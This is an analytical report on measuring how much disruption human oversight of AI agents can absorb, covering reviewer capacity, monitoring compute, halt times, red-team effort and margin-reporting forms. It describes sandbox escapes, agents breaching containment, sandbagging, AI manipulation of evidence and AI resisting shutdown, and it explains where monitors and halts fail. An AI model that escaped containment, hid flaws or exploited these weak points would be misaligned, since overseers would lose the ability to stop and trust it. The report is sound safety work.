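Oversight can lose 10% of its staff or 10% of its speed, but not both, because 18 reviewers working at 90% speed can handle only 972 alerts a day, which is too few.

Average performance can hide an overload. Suppose one team works at 84% of its normal speed for ten days, and another works at 50% for two days, 80% for three days and full speed for five. Both average 84% over the ten days. The first can handle 1,008 alerts a day and never falls behind, but the second builds up a backlog of 920 in the first five days, even without feedback.

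Wrong verdicts are harder to notice than slow ones because an alert leaves the backlog even when a reviewer misjudges it. Liu compares people's answers before and after they see wrong AI advice. Suppose reviewers get about 80% of these cases right on their own and 60% after reading the advice. If the assistant is wrong on 20 alerts a day, reviewers misjudge eight of them instead of four. If a fault makes it wrong on 200, they misjudge 80. The backlog might even shrink, since agreeing with the assistant takes less time than checking it, so a company that tracks only its backlog could mistake this shock for an improvement.

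### When monitoring runs short of compute

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model) as the activity it monitors. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. This percentage varies considerably between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson linked the figure to internal research. OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so the share of the company's budget that goes on monitoring cannot be calculated from this estimate.

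Suppose the models use 100 units of compute and their monitoring uses 20. If a fault removes a share s of the total and the company keeps the models at full speed, the share of monitoring that survives is

1 − 6s.

If the company keeps its models running at full speed, a 5% loss of compute removes 30% of the monitoring, and a loss of about 17% removes all of it. If it instead slows the models in proportion to the loss, monitoring stays complete after any loss and only the output falls. The amount of compute that oversight can lose therefore depends almost entirely on a scheduling rule, which a company can check in advance.

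A burst of suspicious activity could also make a fixed budget too small. Suppose the detectors take 5 of the 20 units and the investigators take the other 15. If twice as many cases need investigation, those 15 units cover only half of them.

The worst case is that monitoring stops while the models keep running. In the reviewer example, this has the same effect as losing all 20 reviewers, so with feedback, unseen problems pass the threshold in under four days. If the company stores complete logs, its monitors can catch up later, but only as fast as their spare compute allows. With 10% spare compute, they need ten days to catch up after a one-day outage.

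The alternative is to stop the models whenever monitoring stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and halting research workloads, which is designed to stop model output if the system itself goes down. A company could apply the same rule to its monitors, and it would then lose research time during an outage instead of control. The rule would be harder to keep for a service that customers use every day.

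### How long people have to respond

Raising an alert, deciding whether to intervene and halting the model all take time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it then has a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm. Control Room halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If each step takes the full time allowed, the total is an hour and 35 seconds.

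The 35-second halt takes up only 1% of a response that uses the full hour, so removing the delay would make little difference. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The delay comes from stored copies of the permissions that let models run. Reliability matters far more than speed, as OpenAI's September incident showed. The new halt acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher's program having a working stop function.

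An agent can escape its restrictions within about the hour that staff are allotted to stop it. OpenAI describes a model that took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it was working in, and then uploaded its work to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up. Even if monitoring had caught the first attempt at once, staff who used their full hour would have stopped the model just after it got out.

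An organisation can calculate its margin by dividing the time an agent needs to do serious harm by the time the organisation needs to respond. If harm takes three hours and the response takes one, the agent could become three times as fast before harm outpaces the response. If a staff shortage doubles the response time, the agent could become only 1.5 times as fast. The response also starts late if monitoring misses the first signs, and a long task may have no single action that looks alarming. OpenAI notes that checking individual actions is no longer enough to follow the intent of models that work for hours, days or weeks.

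Having more agents also increases the harm they can do before they stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each of 10,000 agents takes one action every ten seconds, they take 35,000 actions during a 35-second halt and about 3.6 million during the full response. If one action in a million causes harm, the agents would take an average of more than three harmful actions before they stopped.

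Automatic halts remove the wait for a decision. OpenAI's systems now stop a research job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so the response to such a clear-cut violation takes little longer than detecting it. But every false alarm also stops work, so automatic halts suit boundaries that a model should never cross better than behaviour that is merely suspicious.

### Cutting the power

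If a company cannot or will not stop its own system, a government might try to cut the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law. It focuses on the case where people would most want a power cut, with a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. Even then, if private firms refuse to act, a shutdown would realistically have to go through the courts.

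A court order might still not stop the system. Officials would have to find the hardware, and many data centres have backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. They criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

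An organisation should not plan on the government cutting power in response to any shock that must be handled within hours. If a court took one day to issue an order and backup power lasted two more, the system would stop after three days, about 70 times OpenAI's one-hour target.

### Surviving any one failure

Power grid operators run the grid so that it keeps working after the loss of any single major component, such as a generator or a transmission line. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, where N is the number of components. People overseeing AI could use a similar rule.

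A company would apply it to oversight by removing each person, program, data source and account, one at a time, and checking whether people could still notice, correct and stop what its AI systems do within the stated time. The next table shows how the company in the reviewer example might do.

| What fails | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 19 people can handle 1,140 alerts a day | Yes, if someone else has the same skills |
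| The program that delivers alerts | Reviewers see nothing while agents keep working | No, unless the agents stop |
| The data centre that runs the monitors | Monitoring stops | Only if the models stop too |
| The automatic halt | Someone has to stop the agents by hand | Only if that person can do it in time |

OpenAI's oversight failed this test in September, when the automatic halt broke and the manual stop came too late. Components that share a cause of failure, such as monitors that run on the same model, should count as one component.

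Withstanding the loss of any one component is only a minimum, because several can fail at once. In August 2019, Britain's grid was prepared to lose 1,000 megawatts of generation. After a lightning strike, it lost more than that when a wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators stopped almost together, and about a million customers lost power. An adversary could cause such a combination on purpose. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since a system with 50 components has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

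The protection the rule gives also depends on how fast people make repairs. Suppose each of 50 components fails independently about once a year. If a repair takes one day, the chance that another component fails in the meantime is about 13%. If it takes 30 days, as training a new reviewer easily could, the chance is about 98%. A company that passes the test but repairs slowly will spend much of the year one failure away from losing control.

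## How much red-team effort control withstands

Removing components one at a time shows how oversight copes with accidents, but an adversary would search for whichever combination defeats it. A red team, a group of people or AI agents whose job is to make a safeguard fail, does that search for the organisation. The effort the team needs can serve as a measure of the margin. People have counted that effort in hours, money, computing power and attempts. Any of these puts different mixtures of shocks on one scale, because the red team picks the mixture.

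### The cost to break a system

The idea comes from computer security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already rated codes this way. A system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can reuse the same attack on ten or more victims.

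Schechter proposed measuring this cost with rewards. If a company pays $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product, a criminal could have bought the attack for the same price, so breaking that product costs at most $5,000. To get a lower bound for its own product, the company offers a reward for each new flaw and repairs the flaws until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward. Starting low and raising the reward over time saves money, because a tester who waits for a higher reward may lose it to someone else. Ozment later recast this scheme as an auction and described fundamental problems with it.

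Rewards would work less well for AI oversight. An unclaimed reward shows only that nobody who had heard of it and had access to the system found an attack worth reporting. Few outsiders have access to a company's internal monitors, so the company will mostly have to pay testers for their time and measure their effort in hours.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, worked out what such hours could mean. Reliability engineers measure how long a machine runs before it fails, but a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replace time with the attacker's effort, which can include money, skill and practice on a different system. They can then express security as a probability, such as the chance that a system resists an attack of a given size. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues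 (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, described two experiments on the practical problem of measuring attackers' effort and reward.

A red team can help estimate how likely a breach is for a given amount of effort, but not how much effort attackers will make. Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005) point out in *Economics of Software Security* that risk also depends on the number of potential adversaries. Suppose a breach takes 100,000 hours of effort on average and every hour is equally likely to produce one. A single attacker who spends 100 hours has a 0.1% chance of success. If a thousand people each spend 100 hours, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

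### When the red team finds nothing

A red team that spends 3,000 hours without success has shown that it needs more than 3,000 hours, but not how many more. To go further, we have to assume something about how success depends on effort. The simplest assumption is a constant failure rate λ, so that each hour has the same small chance of a breach whatever happened before. The probability of no breach in T hours is then

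exp(−λT).

If the breach rate were above about 3/T, the chance of going T hours without a breach would be less than 5%. So after T hours without a breach, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/T. For 3,000 hours, that means fewer than about one breach per 1,000 hours.

A red team that finds no breaches in 3,000 hours has learned very little about what an adversary could do with 10,000 hours, because it can't tell whether breaches occur once per 1,000 hours or once per million. At one per 1,000 hours, the adversary would expect ten breaches and would almost certainly get at least one. At one per million, the chance of getting any would be only 1%.

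Under the earthquake method described earlier, a high-confidence margin requires 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 5%. The adversary's effort multiplied by λ must then be below about 0.051, and since λ could be as high as 3/T, the margin is about T/58. A 3,000-hour test without a breach therefore supports a margin of only 51 hours. To cover an adversary with 10,000 hours, the red team would have to work for about 580,000 hours without finding a breach, which would take more than 300 people working for a year.

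Attempts to demonstrate extremely high reliability in software had been notably unsuccessful, so Littlewood and colleagues advised researchers to begin with systems that need only modest security, where enough breaches occur to study. Human control over AI needs extremely high security, since a single breach could be too many.

### Attackers learn and defenders make repairs

The constant rate is itself doubtful. Engineers usually treat faults as independent random events with known distributions, as Deswarte and Kaâniche note in *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*. They accept this assumption for hardware faults and, roughly, for most software bugs, but not for attacks.

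Attackers get better as they learn. Suppose they must spend 4,000 hours studying a company's oversight before they have any chance of defeating it, and after that they succeed about once every 100 hours. A red team with 3,000 hours will always fail, so the company could hire a new one every year and be reassured each time. An adversary with 10,000 hours is almost certain to succeed. For the same reason, ten teams working separately for 300 hours each provide different evidence from one team working for 3,000.

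The rate can also fall, because a team usually tries its best ideas first, and if these fail, its later hours are less likely to succeed. Evaluators could then wrongly conclude that the system has no flaws left, when the team has only run out of ideas. Money is better spent on a second team with a different background than on more hours from the first.

Measured effort can also go out of date, because developers usually fix the safeguards after a breach. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that AISI had needed six hours to find a general way past the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier version. AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

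A repair adds more to the margin when fewer other flaws remain. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and a red team would need 1,000 hours on average to find any particular one. The team finds the first after about 100 hours. Once the company has repaired it, the next takes about 111 hours, so the repair has added only 11 hours. The last takes about 1,000 hours, and finding all ten takes about 2,900. A company should therefore record the effort between successes, because gaps that barely lengthen suggest that many flaws remain.

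Repairs also depend on companies hearing about the flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a safeguard weakness once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

### Published effort figures

The best-known figures concern safeguards against misuse, which stop a model from helping people do harm. For the UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), expert testers attacked the biological-misuse safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long.

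If each figure comes from one search, luck could account for much of the difference. Assuming a constant rate of success, a single success after seven hours is consistent with an average time of about 2 to 280 hours. Two equally strong safeguards would produce a gap this large in the same direction about 2% of the time. So the second model's safeguards were very probably stronger, but the true ratio could be close to 1 or well over 1,000. The kind of work involved is better evidence of improvement than the ratio, because a publicly known weakness was enough against the first model, while the second required a new attack.

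The improvement was also uneven. AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and some recent systems still failed quickly. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found almost no link between a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards. Their strength depended on how much work the developer had put into them, so a company cannot count on its margin growing as its models improve.

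Some testers report effort in money instead of time. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models with the same automated tools and estimated the cost of finding an attack method that worked reliably. For two of the models, the cost was under $300. FAR.AI found no such method against the other two and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000, a lower bound that it says is "not a certificate of safety". These figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful attacks about tenfold.

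Red-team effort can also be measured in attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt defeats a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. But attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer, and one who repeats the same mistake would need more.

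### AI agents as the red team

OpenAI has published the largest effort figure of this kind, and it concerns containment, which is closer to human control than misuse is. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) explains that, after the incidents described earlier, the company had its strongest models attack the environment where it trains and tests new ones. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). They found ways past several of the boundaries meant to contain them, in some cases through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI has since made repairs and tightened its restrictions.

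Because the agents succeeded, their budget is an upper bound on the effort needed to break the old environment. The bound is probably loose, since the budget covers every flaw they found and finding the first must have taken less. OpenAI also told the agents to look for flaws and gave some of them source code and technical documents, help that a model in training might not have. For the repaired environment, the budget would become informative only if agents used a similar amount again and found nothing.

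AI agents may be the only practical way to supply the red-team effort that a high-confidence margin requires. Suppose a red team uses 300 billion tokens, and a million tokens do the work of one expert hour. That is 300,000 expert hours, and if the agents found nothing, the margin would be about 5,100 hours. If an expert hour takes 10 million tokens, the margin drops to about 510 hours. Nobody has established how many tokens equal an expert hour, and the number changes with the agents' tools. In one of AISI's cyber tests, an agent with better tools and instructions matched the ordinary version's score with about 13% of the tokens.

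The calculation also treats every token as an independent chance of success. But thousands of copies of one model share its blind spots, just as monitors built on one model do. A red team of several different models and some people would give better evidence for the same money.

AI agents used to test the boundaries that hold AI could also find a flaw and not report it. AISI has confirmed that models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to. By late 2025 it had not detected any model doing so unprompted, but it expects detection methods to become less effective as models improve. A company could plant 50 known flaws and check whether its agents report them. If they report all 50, the company can be 95% confident that they would miss or hide fewer than about 6% of similar flaws. However, an agent that recognised the planted flaws could report those and still hide others.

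### What effort leaves out

A figure for misuse safeguards doesn't measure the margin of human control. If someone talks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question, staff may still notice, correct the fault and switch the model off. A model could also refuse every harmful request from users while its developers lose track of what its agents are doing. The two may even be diverging. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

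To measure control, a red team needs a goal that counts as losing control, such as leaving staff unable to stop a company's coding agents within an hour. AISI has begun to red-team the monitors that AI companies use internally, which is closer to such a test. In November 2026, AISI published a case study showing that the choice of attack strategy can make these tests misleading. A monitor that withstands a lot of effort spent on a poor strategy may fail after little effort spent on a good one.

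A human red team may also differ from a misaligned AI system in ways that make the estimate too high or too low. People can usually try as often as they like, but an AI system that staff catch may not get a second chance. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and staff catch half of the failures and then shut the system down. A red team that keeps trying after being caught will eventually succeed, while the AI system has only about a 2% chance. In this respect, counting attempts makes oversight look weaker than it is.

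An AI system might already be working inside the company, know its procedures better than any hired tester, and be able to wait until the company is vulnerable. It might also have prepared its attack long before. Littlewood and colleagues describe attackers who tamper with a system's design before anyone uses it. Nearly all the effort goes into planting the flaw rather than triggering it, so hours spent attacking the finished system would not measure this threat. They also count bribery and blackmail as attacks, but a company would normally forbid its red team to use either, so the measured margin would cover only the attacks its rules allow.

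Schechter's comparison of cost with gain also fails here. A thief gives up when a break-in costs more than the loot is worth, but an AI system trying to avoid shutdown would not base its decision on money. Its overseers should compare the measured red-team effort with the effort the system could make, which depends on how much computing power it can use without being noticed.

### Stating a budget that stays comparable

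The price of a given amount of attack effort is falling. Epoch AI counted around 2,500 vulnerability disclosures in July 2026, about five times the record from before Claude Mythos, and treats this as one sign that AI has become useful for cyber work. If the price of the same work halves every six months, an attack that costs $100,000 today will cost $25,000 in a year, even if the safeguards don't change. A margin stated in dollars therefore needs to include the date it was measured. A margin stated in expert hours stays meaningful for longer, but it no longer indicates how many adversaries could afford the attack. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports a call for tests that measure the effort or cost an attack requires, because existing tests have become too easy.

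A reader also needs to know who did the work and under what conditions. In 2025, VentureBeat reported that 16 security researchers with 40 hours to test OpenAI's ChatGPT agent found seven general ways to compromise it. That is one for about every 91 hours of work if each researcher had 40 hours, or one for about every six if they shared 40 hours. The table shows an invented statement that avoids this ambiguity.

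| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Staff cannot stop the coding agents within an hour |
| System | The models, monitors and rules in use on 1 December 2026, with no repairs during the test |
| Attackers | Six security engineers and 200 copies of a named AI model, with a list of their tools |
| Effort | 3,000 working hours and 40 billion tokens, costing $800,000 at that day's prices |
| Access | The monitors' source code, but no administrator accounts |
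| Forbidden | Bribery, threats and breaking into buildings |
| Result | First success after 1,900 hours and 22 billion tokens, second after 2,600 hours and 31 billion |

A change from one year to the next in the effort needed to defeat the safeguards could come from better safeguards or better attackers. A company can separate the two by storing the attacker from the first test, including its AI model, tools and instructions, and running it again a year later alongside the best attacker then available. Suppose the stored attacker needed 10 billion tokens the first time and needs 20 billion now, while the new attacker needs only 5 billion. The safeguards have become twice as hard for the same attacker to defeat, but attackers have become four times as efficient, so a successful attack now takes half as many tokens as it did in the first test.

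If the company has repaired exactly the flaws that the stored attacker found the first time, the attacker loses its value, because it will do badly even against safeguards that are otherwise no stronger. To check whether the improvement extends beyond the attacks its engineers have seen, the company could withhold some of the successful attacks from the engineers making the repairs. This would leave known flaws open, so it is safe only on a test copy that runs no real work.

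## Combining the measures and reporting a margin

An attacker would choose the most effective combination of shocks, but ordinary events can combine them too. When a company starts using a new AI model, the model's work may be harder to follow, monitors tuned to the old model may raise more false alarms, and managers may reassign reviewers to the launch. Overseers then face three shocks at once, so margins measured for one shock at a time can badly overstate how much disruption overseers can absorb.

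### When shocks arrive together

In the earlier reviewer example, 20 people who can each handle 60 alerts a day face 1,000 alerts. Suppose a launch makes each alert take 10% longer to review, raises the number of alerts by 10% and takes away two reviewers.

| What changes | Alerts per day | Alerts the team can handle | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reviews | 1,000 | 1,091 | 91 |
| More alerts | 1,100 | 1,200 | 100 |
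| Fewer reviewers | 1,000 | 1,080 | 80 |
| Longer reviews and more alerts | 1,100 | 1,091 | −9 |
| Longer reviews and fewer reviewers | 1,000 | 982 | −18 |
| More alerts and fewer reviewers | 1,100 | 1,080 | −20 |
| All three | 1,100 | 982 | −118 |

The team can cope with any one of these changes, but any two overload it, because they all draw on the same spare capacity. The team could absorb 20% longer reviews, 20% more alerts or the loss of almost 17% of its staff if only one of these happened. The launch uses 50%, 50% and 60% of these limits respectively, or 160% in total. Adding the shares works fairly well here, as it did in the earlier example with lost coverage and compromised monitors.

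Adding up the shares of each safeguard's margin that a shock uses can give a badly wrong answer when safeguards back each other up. Suppose an automated monitor and a team of reviewers each catch 95% of serious faults, their misses are independent, and the company requires them to catch 90% between them. Either one can stop working completely and the company still meets its standard, so each has a margin of 100%. But if both become 30% less effective, each catches only 66.5% of faults, and together they miss 11%. The company then falls short of its standard, even though the shares add up to only 60%.

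Shocks with a common cause also coincide far more often than their separate rates suggest. If each of the three shocks occurred independently in 5% of weeks, two or more would coincide about once every two and a half years. But if the company launches a model each quarter and every launch brings all three shocks, they coincide four times a year. TechSpot reported that containment and the kill switch both failed in OpenAI's September incident.

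A company cannot test every combination of shocks, so it should start with events that would cause several at once, such as a launch, a power cut or a dispute that makes staff resign.

### When shocks repeat

Shocks can also combine over time, if a second arrives before oversight has recovered from the first. Ecologists study this with the flow-kick method, which Krakovská and colleagues include in their review. The method repeatedly lets a system recover for a fixed time (the flow), then imposes a sudden loss of a fixed size (the kick). The resilience boundary separates the combinations of recovery time and loss that the system can withstand indefinitely from those that eventually push it out of its basin.

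Suppose oversight fails once it has lost 60 points of coverage, and it regains half of the lost coverage between shocks. If each shock removes 20 points, the loss peaks at 20, then 30, then 35, and approaches 40 without reaching the threshold. A single 35-point shock doesn't cause failure either, but repeated shocks of that size produce peaks of 35, 52.5 and 61.25, so the third crosses the threshold.

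In general, if a share f of the loss remains when the next shock of size k arrives, the peak after n shocks is

k(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f).

Oversight survives repeated shocks of k points indefinitely only if k is no more than 60(1 − f), which is 30 points when f is one half. If each shock were 31 points, the fifth would be the first to cross the threshold, so a company could survive four and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

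The next table assumes that oversight regains half of its loss every month.

| Months between shocks | Share of loss remaining | Largest repeated shock that oversight survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 18 points |
| 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 2 | 25% | 45 points |
| 4 | 6% | 56 points |

Even these figures may be too generous, because real recovery may slow as the loss grows. In the toy model with a = 0.4 and r = 1 per month, oversight can recover from a single loss of almost 60 points, but it fails at the twelfth shock if it loses 10 points every month.

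Krakovská and colleagues give an example with two model fish populations. Both settle at 100 kilotonnes, collapse if they fall below 20, and recover from small losses at the same speed, but at intermediate sizes the second grows up to 32% more slowly. If fishing removes 24 kilotonnes every six months, the first population survives and the second does not. As with the steady push described earlier, neither the distance to the threshold nor the recovery from small losses distinguishes the two populations.

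For systems with more than one variable, the resilience boundary is conservative because it rules out every pattern that pushes the system out of its basin, even if a later kick pushes it back in. That seems the right rule for oversight, since nobody should rely on a later accident to undo the effects of an earlier one.

### A form for reporting a margin

A margin should come with enough detail for someone else to recalculate it. The table shows a completed form for Larkfield, an invented company whose review team matches the one in the example above.

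| Item | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| System | Review of alerts about Larkfield's coding agents, by 20 reviewers |
| Shock and unit | Extra alerts for ten days, as a percentage of the normal 1,000 a day |
| Other shocks | None: every reviewer is at work and there is no backlog at the start |
| Failure test | A backlog remains when the time allowed runs out |
| Time allowed | 30 days from the end of the surge |
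| Method | Simulation, with a feedback rate measured on small backlogs |
| Best estimate | 44% |
| Direction of likely error | Too high, because feedback may be stronger in large backlogs |
| High-confidence margin | 24% |
| Largest plausible shock | 35%, from a faulty monitor update (the worst so far caused 30%) |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, or sooner if Larkfield adopts a new model or normal alerts pass 1,050 a day |

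The simulation uses the earlier backlog equation, in which each waiting alert leads to φ further alerts a day. Larkfield's best estimate of φ is 0.05, which gives the margin of 44%. The company is 95% sure that φ is below 0.1, and at 0.1 the margin is 31%. Larkfield then allows for randomness with the earlier high-confidence formula, which multiplies the margin by 0.78 when βR = 0.15, reducing it from 31% to 24%.

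Comparing the margin with the largest plausible shock shows whether oversight is adequate. Larkfield's is inadequate because its high-confidence margin of 24% is smaller than the 35% surge it has to expect, even though its best estimate of 44% is larger. Hiring two more reviewers would raise the high-confidence margin to 39%, but if one of the 22 reviewers were ill when the surge came, the margin would fall to 32%, which is again too low. This is why the form includes a line for other shocks.

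The expiry line matters just as much. If normal alerts grow by 5% in a month and nothing else changes, the high-confidence margin drops from 24% to 17%. With only an expiry date, the 24% figure could stay in use after such a drop, so Larkfield also lists the changes that would make it expire early.

Larkfield would need a separate form for each kind of shock and at least one for a likely combination. It should not merge them into a single resilience score, because measures of resilience can rank the same systems in opposite orders, and an average would hide the disagreement. Krakovská and colleagues cite simulations that compared a lake food web dominated by plankton-eating fish with one dominated by fish that eat other fish. The first web was more resilient when judged by the final speed of recovery after a small disturbance, but less resilient when judged by the whole path of recovery.

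### What companies already have to report

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a margin. AI companies may follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). METR (2025) lists "appropriate safety margins" in a template for company safety frameworks that draws on the Code. The word "appropriate" lets a company choose the margin's size and unit.

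OpenAI uses the same phrase in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the public summary of its framework under the Code. Its example of a safety margin is to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company cannot rule this out. That is a sensible allowance for error in judging what a model can do, but it does not indicate how large a shock the people overseeing the model could absorb. OpenAI also undertakes to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold, which is similar to Larkfield's expiry line.

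A safety case would be a natural place to state a margin. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

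卜's summary on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in more detail. The case should cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. A colleague outside the team that wrote the case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company should also have a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

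That last rule would work better with a margin. If a company knows its case holds for a surge of up to 24%, it knows that a surge of 20% does not invalidate it. Without such a figure, staff have to decide during an incident whether the case still holds.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires its Risk Reports to include the threats considered, evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and how effective they are, the remaining risk from each threat, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy does not list a distance to failure among these requirements, although a discussion of how well safeguards work could easily include one. Anthropic also promises to report when its practice departed from what an earlier report described, which would help a reader judge whether an old margin still applied.

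Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy requires a company to state how far its oversight is from failing, and the Code and OpenAI's training guidelines do not appear to either. A company can therefore meet all these commitments without working out that distance.

### What an outside reviewer should ask

A reviewer who receives a form like Larkfield's could start with the questions below. The second column lists answers that suggest a poor estimate.

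| Question | Sign of a poor estimate |
|---|---|
| When did the company choose the failure test and the largest plausible shock? | After it saw the result |
| Which combinations of shocks did it try? | None |
| How soon could the same shock come again? | The estimate assumes a full recovery first |
| Who can order a pause, and when did they last practise it? | Nobody in particular, or never |
| Which assumption matters most, and what if it is wrong? | Nobody has recalculated the margin without it |
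| Did a second team get a similar answer? | Only one team made an estimate |
| Did AI systems produce any of the evidence? | Yes, and nobody checked their work |
| Who disagreed? | Nobody, or managers overruled them to meet a deadline |

The first question matters because Larkfield would be tempted to settle on 20% as its largest plausible shock if it had already calculated a margin of 24%. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, urges AI companies to publish their criteria before they decide whether their safeguards are adequate, and says there is almost no literature on what adequate safeguards would be.

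Carlucci and colleagues searched published safety frameworks and laws for the people responsible for each part of oversight. They found someone authorised to expand an AI system's use, but no named person or body with the authority to pause or restrict it. Such people may exist inside companies without appearing in public documents, so a reviewer asking about pauses should ask for a name.

Second teams are useful because these analyses depend on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts, working from the same documents, would diagram the oversight system differently and find different hazards. If two teams reach 24% and 60%, that gap is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than either team's own range.

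Evidence from AI systems needs special care when those systems could gain from a favourable result. For companies whose models can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends considering whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. A reviewer could ask the company to recalculate the margin using only evidence that people have checked. If the margin falls sharply, the original figure depended on trusting the systems under oversight.

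Ignored dissent is perhaps the most worrying sign. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before the company's AI went rogue. The executives told them that tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The dissenting reports in OpenAI's later guidelines would at least record such warnings where a reviewer could find them.

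Reviewers can ask these questions only if companies give them access. Anthropic requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and say whether they disagree with its main claims.

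In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. A reviewer checking a margin would need alert logs, staffing records and the results of failed drills, and might learn little from access to the model alone.

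### Objections to publishing a number

A number may give false assurance, because readers could remember "24%" and forget that it applies to one kind of surge, with every reviewer at work. Carlucci and colleagues also argue that nobody can yet quantify the risk of losing control, because there is no accepted way to break the path to it into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no mature test of how readily models misbehave.

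These are good reasons to distrust any stated probability of catastrophe. They apply less to Larkfield's figure, which depends on staffing, workloads and a feedback rate that the company can measure. They apply much more to a margin for capability jumps, where the uncertainty may be so large that no margin remains at high confidence. The company should then write "none established" on the form. That entry is informative, and a company that publishes no form can avoid admitting that it has no established margin.

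A company that keeps running its agents has already decided that its oversight can absorb whatever is likely to happen, even if it reports no margin. Stating a margin lets other people find mistakes in that decision.

A company could also treat a published margin as a target and raise it without improving oversight. Suppose Larkfield tells its reviewers to spend 20% less time on each alert. Each can then handle 75 a day instead of 60, and the high-confidence margin rises from 24% to 61%. Oversight appears able to withstand a surge more than twice as large, but the hurried reviewers will miss more faults. The company could also raise the margin by defining a milder failure or rehearsing the drill it expects.

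One remedy is to publish the margin alongside a measure that gets worse when someone games the margin, such as the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. Another is to let outsiders choose the shock and its timing. Neither can fully prevent gaming, and the pressure to game the margin would grow if a regulator allowed companies to release models only when their margins exceeded a fixed level. For now, margins are probably more useful for finding weaknesses than for passing or failing a company.

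The objection about attackers is harder to answer, because an honest report of the smallest fatal shock also describes the best attack. An adversary who read that oversight can survive losing 60% of its coverage but only 20% of its monitors would know to target the monitors.

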